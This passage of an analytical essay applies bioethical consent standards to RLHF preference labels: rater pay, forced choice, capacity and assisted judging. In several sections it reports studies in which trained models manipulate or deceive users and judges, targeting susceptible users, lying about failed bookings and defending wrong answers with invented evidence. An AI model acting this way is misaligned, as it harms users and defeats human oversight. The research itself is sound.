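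The objection does defeat the claim that developers must defer to raters. A rater has no general right to have her label used, unlike a patient, who has a right to make a bad decision about her own treatment. If a developer has good reason to trust a pharmacist over the rater, he can discard her label without wronging her. The exception is a rater who represents the public, because her label is supposed to count even when the developer disagrees.

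A user asking about her own tablets is more like a patient. But if a developer trains the model on her reply of "perfect, thanks", it may give similar answers to people with different infections and different doctors, and she will have judged the answer on their behalf without knowing it.

### Consent is valid or invalid, but evidence comes in degrees

Consent to surgery has to be either valid or invalid in law, because the surgeon either operates or doesn't. But a preference label can be slightly informative, so it seems wrong to call it invalid just because the rater was a little tired.

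However, the conditions for consent also come in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp describe competence as a continuum with no natural breaks, where institutions set a cutoff for practical reasons. They suggest an experienced surgeon is probably more competent to consent to surgery than a frightened young soldier, even if both are above the cutoff. The Belmont commission thought it impossible to say exactly where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

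A developer can keep these degrees when using labels. If each of the three conditions holds independently for 90% of judgments, all three hold for about 73%. Suppose those judgments always match the rater's preference and the rest are coin flips. A label for A is then about 6.4 times as likely from someone who prefers A as from someone who prefers B. If voluntariness holds only half the time, the ratio falls to about 2.4. If it never holds, the ratio is 1, however capable and well informed the raters are. Real failures often occur together, and they may push every rater toward the same answer instead of producing random labels.

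Developers still need a cutoff when they decide which labels to keep. For Faden and Beauchamp, one set of consent rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more autonomous consents, rejects fewer of them by mistake, and accepts fewer that aren't autonomous. To apply this to labels, suppose that 700 of 1,000 reflect the raters' own views. A minimum reading time keeps 600 of these and 100 of the other 300, while a medical quiz keeps 400 of the 700 and 20 of the 300. About 95% of the labels the quiz keeps reflect the raters' views, compared with 86% for the reading time, but the quiz discards 200 more labels that do. The choice depends on whether the developer is shorter of data or more worried about errors.

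Miller and Wertheimer would require more understanding when more is at stake, and developers could sensibly screen raters more strictly for medical questions than for birthday poems. High stakes don't make a given label weaker evidence, but they are a reason to demand more evidence, because relying on a weak label does more harm.

### Agreeing to take part

A rater also consents in the ordinary sense by accepting the job, and a user may do so by letting a company train on her conversations. These agreements determine what the company may do with people's time and data, but they don't make anyone's judgments good evidence.

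A rater may have read a clear contract, know the pay and the purpose of the work, and be free to quit whenever she likes. Her consent would be hard to fault. But she may still reach the antibiotics question on her fortieth comparison of the day and pick A without knowing anything about relapse.

Suppose a pharmacist puts the same question to a chatbot out of curiosity. It gives her answer B and she presses thumbs-up, unaware that the company uses these ratings for training. She never agreed to that and may well object. But her rating is still good evidence of her preference, because nobody pressured her, she understands the medicine, and she would have pressed thumbs-down for A.

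Informing raters fully can conflict with getting valid judgments from them. If researchers want to know whether raters reward flattery, telling the raters in advance will probably make them look out for it. For such cases, the Belmont commission said it is often sufficient to warn participants that some features of a study will stay undisclosed until the end. It allowed incomplete disclosure only if the study needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. It also required researchers to distinguish disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that would merely be inconvenient. A company could follow the same rules with its raters.

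### Doubts about consent and AI

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) doubt that consent can work with AI at all. They argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to the initial use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. A voice actor who records samples for an audiobook system can't foresee that it might imitate her in a political endorsement. Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model may require retraining the model, and even then some influence may remain.

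These are serious problems for permission, but they don't make a judgment worse evidence. A developer learns just as much from a label whether or not the rater can withdraw it later. The problem of unforeseen uses does have a counterpart in RLHF, though. If a rater picks a response because it is kind, a reward model trained on labels like hers may also score kinder responses higher in a conversation about chest pain, where she would have wanted the chatbot to be blunt. No condition on her original judgment can prevent this, because it depends on how the reward model generalizes.

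In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) question the conditions for informed consent more directly, arguing that people might be unable to resist a social robot's influence even when they know exactly how it works. They compare this to growing attached to a film character one knows is fictional. Social robots use smiles, eye contact and other human signals to make people respond as they would to a living being, and the paper argues that these responses may be rooted in biology. In one experiment it cites, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script suited to their cultural background. In another, people followed a robot the wrong way during an evacuation.

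If they are right, informing people won't always make their choices voluntary, which is a reason to check the two conditions separately. The evidence for chatbots is indirect, though. The experiments show that robots can influence people, but the claim that informed people can't resist is mostly inferred from how deep-seated social instincts are. Berzuk and colleagues emphasize that physical robots tend to affect people more strongly than characters on a screen. A chatbot has no face or body, but it may still influence a user who judges its answer just after a friendly conversation with it.

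## Voluntariness: pressure on raters and influence by the model being judged

Bioethicists recognize several influences that can make a choice involuntary. The Belmont commission defined two, coercion (a threat of harm) and undue influence (the offer of an excessive or improper reward). Manipulation steers people without threats or honest reasons, for example by lying, hiding an option or playing on loneliness. An ordinary wage is none of these, and neither is honest persuasion, which gives a person true and relevant reasons and lets her weigh them.

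A developer also needs to know whether an influence changes the label or only the rater's willingness to do the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites press reports that describe Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour on an OpenAI project and accuse the data company Scale AI of widespread wage theft. Such treatment may be seriously wrong, but if a rater earns the same low wage whichever answer she picks, the wage gives her no reason to pick A over B. A two-cent bonus for picking A would raise little ethical concern, but it could make her label worthless as evidence of her preference.

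*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found that higher pay improved the performance of people labeling images, and that longer working time didn't explain the effect. But very generous pay can make the work worse, according to a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) concluded from the survey that unusually high offers attract spammers and make everyone else rush before the tasks run out. Hurried raters produce more random labels, and may also rely on whatever they notice first, such as a friendly opening.

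### Pay that depends on the answer

Some clients penalize raters for disagreeing with one another, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested social and financial incentives on people doing content analysis. The 14 schemes listed by Horton and Shaw, in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, range from a personal appeal with a photo to fines for inaccuracy. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two schemes that clearly worked best were a fine for disagreement and the "Bayesian Truth Serum", which rewards answers that prove more common than raters predicted. The social incentives had no measurable effect.

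Paying raters to match each other can give them a reason to misreport their preferences, whereas on a question with a right answer, working out that answer is often the best way to match. Suppose a pharmacist prefers answer B in the antibiotics case, expects 70% of the other raters to pick A, and earns her fee only if she matches another rater chosen at random. She has a 70% chance of being paid if she picks A and a 30% chance if she picks B. A rater who prefers A faces the same odds, so both have a reason to pick A. If both pick A for the fee, the likelihood ratio is 1.

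*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives a condition under which paying raters for agreement still rewards honesty. Each rater must believe that her own view is the one another rater is most likely to hold. With two possible answers, she must believe there is more than a 50% chance that the other rater agrees with her, so the condition fails for anyone who knows she is in the minority. More elaborate payment rules are meant to correct for this. But *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that such schemes always have an equilibrium in which the reports are uninformative, and may lead otherwise truthful people to report strategically. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), academic reviewers who all reject every paper earn at least as much as they would by reporting honestly.

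A developer can create similar pressure without announcing a fine. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject finished work without paying for it, and *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) points out that the client still keeps the data. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), workers recorded rejections from 10 of 72 clients, and four of those 10 rejected more than a quarter of the work.

A worker whose work is rejected can also lose future jobs, because many clients hire only people with high approval rates. For example, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) required a rate of at least 99%. A worker with 100 completed tasks falls below that rate at her second rejection, while one with 2,500 can have 25 rejections and still qualify. Developers may also drop raters who give too many unexpected answers, which Coyne lists among the choices developers have to make. A worker who doesn't know why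 clients reject work has a reason to give whatever answer looks safe.

People misreport when an honest answer might hurt them. After discarding 59 of 207 survey responses as spam or incomplete, Huang and colleagues found that 79.6% of workers said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to violate their privacy, and 17.1% if they feared someone would use the answer against them. These are self-reports about personal questions, and the survey didn't measure whether fear of rejection changes how workers label text. A direct test would randomly assign raters to different payment rules and compare their labels on the same pairs.

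Raters may also guess what the client wants even when nobody has threatened them. *Whose Ground Truth?* reports that workers often assume the client knows better, so in ambiguous cases they try to judge from the client's standpoint, though they know little about the client's goals. A rater who thinks the client sells a friendly chatbot may pick A for that reason alone. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 69.1% of workers wanted to know the purpose of a confusing question, but explaining the purpose also gives them a clue to the answer the client hopes for.

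### Forced choice

When a form has two buttons and no "neither" option, some raters can continue only by reporting a preference they don't have, even though nobody is threatening them.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and each person answered 15 questions. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. Those who could flip a coin chose to do so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

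Excluding coin flips, 89% of the first group's choices went to the more popular patient, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. If everyone in the second group who wanted a coin flip had picked at random, that 83% would have been about 77%. The difference between 83% and each of the other two figures was statistically significant. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people chose the more popular patient in about 71% of the cases they would rather have left to a coin. A forced label therefore carries some information, but less than a label from someone who has made up her mind, and the data doesn't distinguish between the two.

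Ties are also common when people compare language models. According to *TODO* (2024), they make up 29.4% of a set of judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Yet *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes that instructions to raters typically exclude ties.

Suppose 30% of raters have no preference between A and B, and the rest favor A three to one. If the undecided raters choose at random, A gets 67.5% of the labels, and the fitted score gap falls from 1.1 to about 0.73. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes the same assumption of random choice and argues that the resulting reward model misjudges how strong people's preferences are. Discarding ties keeps the gap at 1.1 but hides that 30% of the raters had no preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties are most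 frequent where models are closely matched, so discarding them makes the models look easier to tell apart than they are.

On the other hand, people may answer "no preference" to avoid choosing, even when they can see a difference. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers gave that answer whenever the difference fell below a threshold. The estimates became more precise, but they understated the differences. The guide doesn't recommend offering "no preference" with its own software, which can't model ties and instead counts each one as half a vote for each side.

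Splitting a vote evenly between two options treats a rater who is torn, like the person choosing between two countries in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, as if they were indifferent. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model conflict and indifference separately. In their simulations, learning people's preferences took considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision.

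A rater in the antibiotics case might be torn between kindness and caution, think both answers equally good, or know too little to choose. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its annotators one label for ties and another for "both bad / cannot judge". Splitting the second label in two could help a developer see whether a pair needs better answers or a different rater.

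### When the answer changes the judge

A chatbot's reply can influence how the user judges that same reply. A surgeon can also talk a patient into an operation, but the surgeon is separate from the operation being judged, and the patient may ask another doctor about it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes this situation with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of decisions over time, in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. If the outside world stays the same, a system that collects approval over two steps maximizes:

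U = Rθ0(a0) + Rθ1(a1)

Here a0 and a1 are the system's two actions, and the person scores each with the preferences she has at that moment. The system can therefore gain by choosing a0 for its effect on θ1, the preferences she uses to score a1.

Suppose a patient consults a chatbot twice. At first she wants accurate advice, so she would give an accurate reply 2 points and a reply telling her to trust her body over her doctors 1 point. If the chatbot tells her to trust her body, she comes to want reassurance, and from then on she gives reassuring replies 5 points and accurate ones 0.

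| Chatbot's replies | Points she gives | Total by her original preferences | Total by her changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate both times | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Reassuring both times | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 | 10 |

The chatbot gets more points by changing her preferences, even though she would originally have rated the result half as highly as accurate advice. Her ratings were sincere, and the second is good evidence of what she wants now. But it isn't evidence of what she wanted when she arrived, because she would have given the same 5 points if she had wanted reassurance all along.

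A system trained only to maximize its next rating would give the accurate reply, which earns 2 points instead of 1. But short horizons don't always help. Clickbait, the paper's counterexample, earns attention immediately and loses the user's trust later. In the antibiotics example, asking for one overall rating at the end makes matters worse. A patient who got two reassuring replies would score both by her changed preferences, while one who got two accurate replies would score them by her original preferences, so the reassuring chatbot would win 10 to 4. The paper suggests that standard RLHF resembles this arrangement, since people judge outputs after reading them.

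The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a recommender system for the video app Kuaishou, holds that user feedback directly reflects real preferences. It argues that using this feedback in place of a reward model therefore reduces reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. This does remove the reward model's own errors, but feedback from real users doesn't always reflect their preferences, as with the patient's 5 points.

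### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in all but one setting the original Llama model generated these ratings. The researchers then repeatedly trained the model on the ratings using Kahneman-Tversky optimization.

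| Setting | What the model learned | Why users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | To encourage drug use, violence or theft | They already wanted encouragement |
| Booking travel | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip | They couldn't see the failure |
| Advice on a risky action | To leave out the harms, so that users would try it | Trying it felt good at first |
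| Politics | To agree with extreme views | They already held those views |

The booking and advice settings fit the bioethical definition of manipulation, because the model got approval by deceiving users or hiding what they needed to know. In the political setting, and for users in the therapy setting who simply wanted encouragement, approval was fairly accurate evidence of what users preferred, but the developer shouldn't have trained on that preference.

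The team then made only some therapy users susceptible by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Mixing in safety data didn't help much to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. In the booking setting, using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

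All the users were simulated, and the team designed them so that harmful behavior would earn their approval. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is especially artificial, because users always had a good experience after choosing the harmful action. The experiments show what training can do when judges are susceptible, but they don't measure how common such judges are.

Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to target. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model first, as Bai and colleagues' workers did, are an exception because they reveal something about themselves.

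Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what happens when a model isn't told what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied that share from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

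Before training, the model cleared about 34% of at-fault posters of blame. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised that rate by 3 to 4 points, and training without them left it unchanged. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it cleared more of both. Asking for honesty made little difference. The rate rose 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request.

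When users' goals were visible during training, the model instead mostly targeted posters who said they wanted validation. It cleared at least 96% of them of blame, whether or not they were at fault.

The validation-seekers' reactions were good evidence of what those users wanted. A developer who checked whether each reaction was voluntary might have found nothing wrong. The model caused harm by applying those users' preferences to people who wanted something else.

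### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Influence can be good, as when Answer B gives the patient reason to change their mind. The formal model can't distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe both. If the reassuring replies in the earlier example were instead lessons in a kind of music that the patient found dull at first and then came to love, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would see nothing wrong with the change in the patient's preferences.

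One test is whether the person would still approve if she learned how the system won her approval. This works well for the booking lies, since a traveler who discovers that she has no ticket will take back her thumbs-up. But the test can miss influence that changes what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender system turns into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants to see conspiracy content, so he may well approve even after learning how the system changed him. The test can also reject harmless influence. A patient may be annoyed to learn that a chatbot chose gentle words because frightened people listen to them more readily, even if its advice was true and she would have followed a blunter version.

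*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five constraints on how AI systems may change people's preferences. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that a person not wish the interaction had gone differently, judging by the preferences she has at the end. Bob could pass this test too.

Bounded influence might catch his case by limiting how far and how fast a system can shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline. But a strict limit would also forbid telling a patient one true sentence about relapse, if it could switch them from A to B at once. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary, and suggest comparing educational systems with a human tutor, but somebody still has to decide which baseline is right.

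Their epistemic integrity constraint says that a system shouldn't, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This rules out lying about a booking. But in one of Williams and colleagues' examples, the model hides a failed booking by asking whether the user really wants to visit New York in such weather, and the weather may be as bad as the model implies.

The other two constraints require a system to limit conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and to preserve her options when her preferences are uncertain. Limiting conflict isn't enough on its own, because a patient could resolve the conflict by ceasing to care about her health. Kanwal and Tran present the constraints as one possible set and acknowledge that applying them involves value judgments.

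*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers a stricter rule that allows only behavior at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the only behavior this rule allows is doing nothing.

A developer collecting judgments can often ask an easier question, which is whether the same influence would have won approval for a bad answer. An accurate explanation of relapse supports B and undermines A. Flattery or half an hour of friendly conversation could help either answer about equally, so it moves the likelihood ratio toward 1 even if it does the user no harm. This question doesn't address whether the influence wronged anyone. It also depends on how well the judge can see through bad arguments, because a persuasive model might invent an equally convincing explanation for A.

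### Differences in power

Kumar (2024) argues in *Consent across power differentials* that if one party has a lot of control over another, it can manipulate any sign it uses to check the other's wishes, even inadvertently. Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation. The babysitter may sincerely want to respect the child's choice, but has already shaped that choice by deciding what to put in front of the child.

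Training can put a model in a similar position, because it adjusts the model to thousands of people's reactions. If a developer rewards a model whenever users say they approve on reflection, training will favor whatever makes them say so, which includes better answers but may also include manipulation with longer-lasting effects.

Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, though the difference probably can't disappear completely. People also need room to change their minds and a way to object. A babysitter can't give up control without neglecting the child, but a developer has more freedom and can ask someone who has never talked with the model to judge a transcript. Some of these judgments should stay out of training, or the model will adapt to them as well.

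### What a collector can do and record

Pressure on paid raters is easier to remove. A developer can pay the same for every honest attempt, whichever answer the rater picks. Spam is still a problem, and Huang and colleagues had to discard more than a quarter of their responses. They recommend paid qualification tasks before the main job, pay of around the minimum wage, and an explanation for each rejection. They advise against minimum response times, because 41.5% of workers said they did other things until the time was up. A developer can also include occasional questions with obvious answers to catch careless raters, as long as it doesn't penalize them for disagreeing on the real questions.

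Raters should also be able to skip comparisons without penalty. If they are paid only for completed comparisons, someone who admits that she can't judge a pair loses income. Hourly pay avoids this, although a few people may then skip nearly everything. The developer can ask them why before deciding whether to keep them on.

A collector should record the payment rule, the options on the form, whether the judge had talked with the model, and the rates of skipping and rejection along with the labels. Rejection rates are most useful when broken down by answer. If the developer rejects labels for B twice as often as labels for A, raters may learn that A is the safer choice. People in the kidney study left 30% of their choices to a coin, so a skip rate near zero may mean that raters don't believe they can skip difficult pairs without penalty.

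## Capacity to judge a given answer

A rater who is under no pressure may still be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Doctors face a similar problem with patients. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer. Surgeons want to amputate her leg below the knee. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. But she has grown more confused over the past year and now seems depressed, so her doctor has to judge whether she can make this decision.

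### Four abilities

The usual definition of capacity lists four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the information, appreciating what it means for oneself, and reasoning about the options. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out this list in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988).

Clinicians check understanding by having the patient explain her illness, the treatment and its risks in her own words. They check appreciation by asking what she believes is wrong with her and what will happen if she goes untreated. A patient can pass one test and fail the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a woman who could repeat her surgeons' warning that her gangrenous feet might kill her, but kept talking about what she would do once her feet healed. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria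 in practice* found that appreciation was the largest category of reasons in court judgments about capacity.

Doctors often misjudge patients' capacity to make decisions when they rely on a general impression. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 hospital patients in which as many as 48% lacked capacity, but their clinical teams had identified only about a quarter of those who did. In another study, five doctors watched the same videotaped assessments, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.46 when researchers gave doctors specific legal standards to apply. The most widely used formal test, the MacArthur interview, takes about 20 minutes and uses questions based on the patient's own decision.

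### Capacity for one decision at a time

Capacity varies with the task and over time, as Faden and Beauchamp stressed, so a doctor has to assess it for each decision. A patient can have a diagnosis or disagree with the doctor and still have capacity. Appelbaum would let the woman with the ulcer refuse surgery if she shows all four abilities, though he would require a relatively high level of each because her life is at stake.

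Many bioethicists reject that last step. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 works on the question. In 22, the authors thought the required level of ability should rise with the stakes. In 12, they wanted to keep the level fixed but ask for stronger evidence that the patient meets it. In the other seven, they endorsed neither view.

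Supporters of a rising threshold point out that a doctor can make two mistakes: letting a patient without capacity come to harm, or overruling a patient who has it. The more dangerous the decision, the worse the first mistake. They add that doctors and courts already raise the threshold for more dangerous decisions, and that anyone who wants a fixed threshold has to say where it lies.

Critics reply that a patient could then be capable of accepting a treatment but incapable of refusing the same treatment, which seems incoherent. They also worry that doctors could overrule almost anyone by declaring the stakes high enough. *Decision-Making Capacity* illustrates the dispute with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether she is making breakfast or trying to get into chef school. Defenders can accept this, because they see the threshold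 as a way to protect people as well as a measure of skill. Kim and Berens (2023) side with the defenders in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*.

For labels, it fits better to keep the required level of capacity fixed and ask for stronger evidence of it when the stakes are high, because high stakes don't make a given label weaker evidence of preference. If a developer does set a higher bar for medical questions, it has to apply that bar to raters who chose either answer. Suppose 50 raters choose A in the antibiotics case, 50 choose B, and a strict test would fail half of each group. If the developer tests only the raters who chose A, because A is the risky answer, 25 labels for A and 50 for B will remain, and an even split will look like a two-to-one preference for B.

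### The four abilities in a rater

| Ability | What a clinician might ask | How a rater can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | What have you decided? | She reverses her choice each time she sees the same pair |
| Understanding | Can you explain the treatment in your own words? | She can't program, so she compares two programs by how tidy they look |
| Appreciation | What will happen if you go untreated? | She can repeat that stopping the tablets risks a relapse, but never pictures this patient falling ill again |
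| Reasoning | What makes this option better than the other? | She is tired, so she sees a point in favor of each answer and picks the shorter one without weighing them |

Appreciation requires a patient to apply the facts to herself, but a rater has to apply them to whoever might act on the answer, because that person will live with the consequences. If a rater fails to do this only because she hasn't been told a fact, she lacks information rather than capacity.

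Tiredness is hard to measure. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour of labeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop paying attention. Fatigue is only one explanation, since the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines and stretched over several weeks.

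### Early experiments on fluent mistakes

The best-known experiments on raters' ability date from 2023 and 2024. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. The results below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

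| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three styles in exactly the wrong order, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most. The researchers admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing, but the gap is large. Carelessness is unlikely to explain it, because crowdworkers passed more than 97% of the attention checks in the team's first experiment, which used a similar setup. The instructions also told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

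In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes such mistakes more common. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

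| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. In the first reading experiment, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than tossing a coin. The judges were still trying, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

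The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments and with invented or selective evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

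The 35 readers had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so a reader would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute just to finish one. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. The readers were probably capable of judging these answers, but not in that time. The programming result has a different weakness, which is that its reward imitated how people check programs instead of coming from people's labels.

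*Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people with high and low scores on a rationality test judged answers. Ten people took the 20-question test and then judged whether GPT-4 had answered 25 similar questions correctly. When they judged the same answers again, high scorers repeated 92% of their judgments and low scorers 45%. High scorers disagreed with the expert labels 8% of the time, and low scorers 34%.

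This is weak evidence that developers should hire rational people. The study had only ten participants, a single doctoral student wrote all the expert labels, and the paper at one point describes the two groups as legal experts and the general population rather than as high and low scorers. The low scorers' 45% self-agreement is also strange, since answering by coin flip would give about 50%. The entry test closely resembled the task, so the result supports testing raters on the work they will do at least as much as testing them for a general trait.

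### Judging stronger models, with and without help

Models have become much stronger since those experiments, but people still seem to judge their answers partly by appearances. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and reported an overwhelming mental load. Researchers have increasingly asked whether AI can help people judge.

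Before letting someone else decide for a patient, doctors try to restore her capacity by treating a fever, explaining things again or bringing in a person she trusts. *The combined supported decision making model*, a proposal for psychiatry, has clinicians offer this kind of support before they assess capacity. An AI assistant could likewise help a rater judge something she couldn't see before, by finding the relevant sentence in a long passage or by running two programs and showing her that one crashes.

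An assistant can also tell the rater which answer is better. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone and the assistant is right 90% of the time. If she always follows it, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she is wrong whenever the assistant is. The developer could have gotten the same labels from the assistant alone. Her labels also aren't evidence of which answer she prefers, because she would have followed the assistant whatever her preference.

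The kind of help raters get therefore matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence or search results. Showing them two contrasting verdicts also seemed to reduce overreliance.

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of judges who didn't already know the answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to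 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this rise is not evidence that the benefit carried over.

These gains don't show that debate is better than asking a good model directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in earlier studies where debate won, the single adviser argued for the correct answer only half the time. It compared several forms of assistance with consulting a strong model free to give its own view, and found that they had no overall advantage in either of its two studies. Accuracy alone may not be a reason to involve people. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges playing people with various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

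Experts defer too, especially outside their exact field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) showed experts the points on which they and a model had disagreed most, and let them keep their own answer or switch. They switched more often when the topic was close to their specialty but not within it. The exercise was small, and changing one's mind after reading a good reason is not a failure. But a developer who hires a cardiologist to judge answers about antibiotics may end up recording the model's opinion as the cardiologist's.

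The assistant may also be least reliable where a person's judgment is most useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested an AI judge on flawed responses. The judge's accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on responses the model had needed a user's feedback to fix than on those it could fix alone.

A developer can check whether a label reflects the rater's judgment or the assistant's by showing raters a wrong verdict from the assistant on some pairs with known answers. If they make more errors on these pairs than raters who get no help, they are deferring to the assistant. The developer should tell raters beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong, though this will also make them more careful than usual.

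### People a capacity test leaves out

People with little schooling, or who are reading in a second language, will fail more tests than a pharmacist. If developers exclude them, the model will learn from people unlike many of its users. Medical ethics guards against such exclusions. According to *Decision-Making Capacity*, philosophers reject any account of capacity on which most ordinary adults would usually lack it, and clinicians are supposed to assess how a patient decides rather than what she chooses.

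Labels depend on who judges. *Whose Gold?* (2026) looked at 2,885 comparisons on which experts and crowdworkers were each unanimous within their own group. The two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both sets of labels ranked the six models in the same order, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would miss the difference, but it would still affect a reward model, which learns from the individual labels. The difference doesn't show that the experts were right each time, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts disagree among themselves for reasons other than error.

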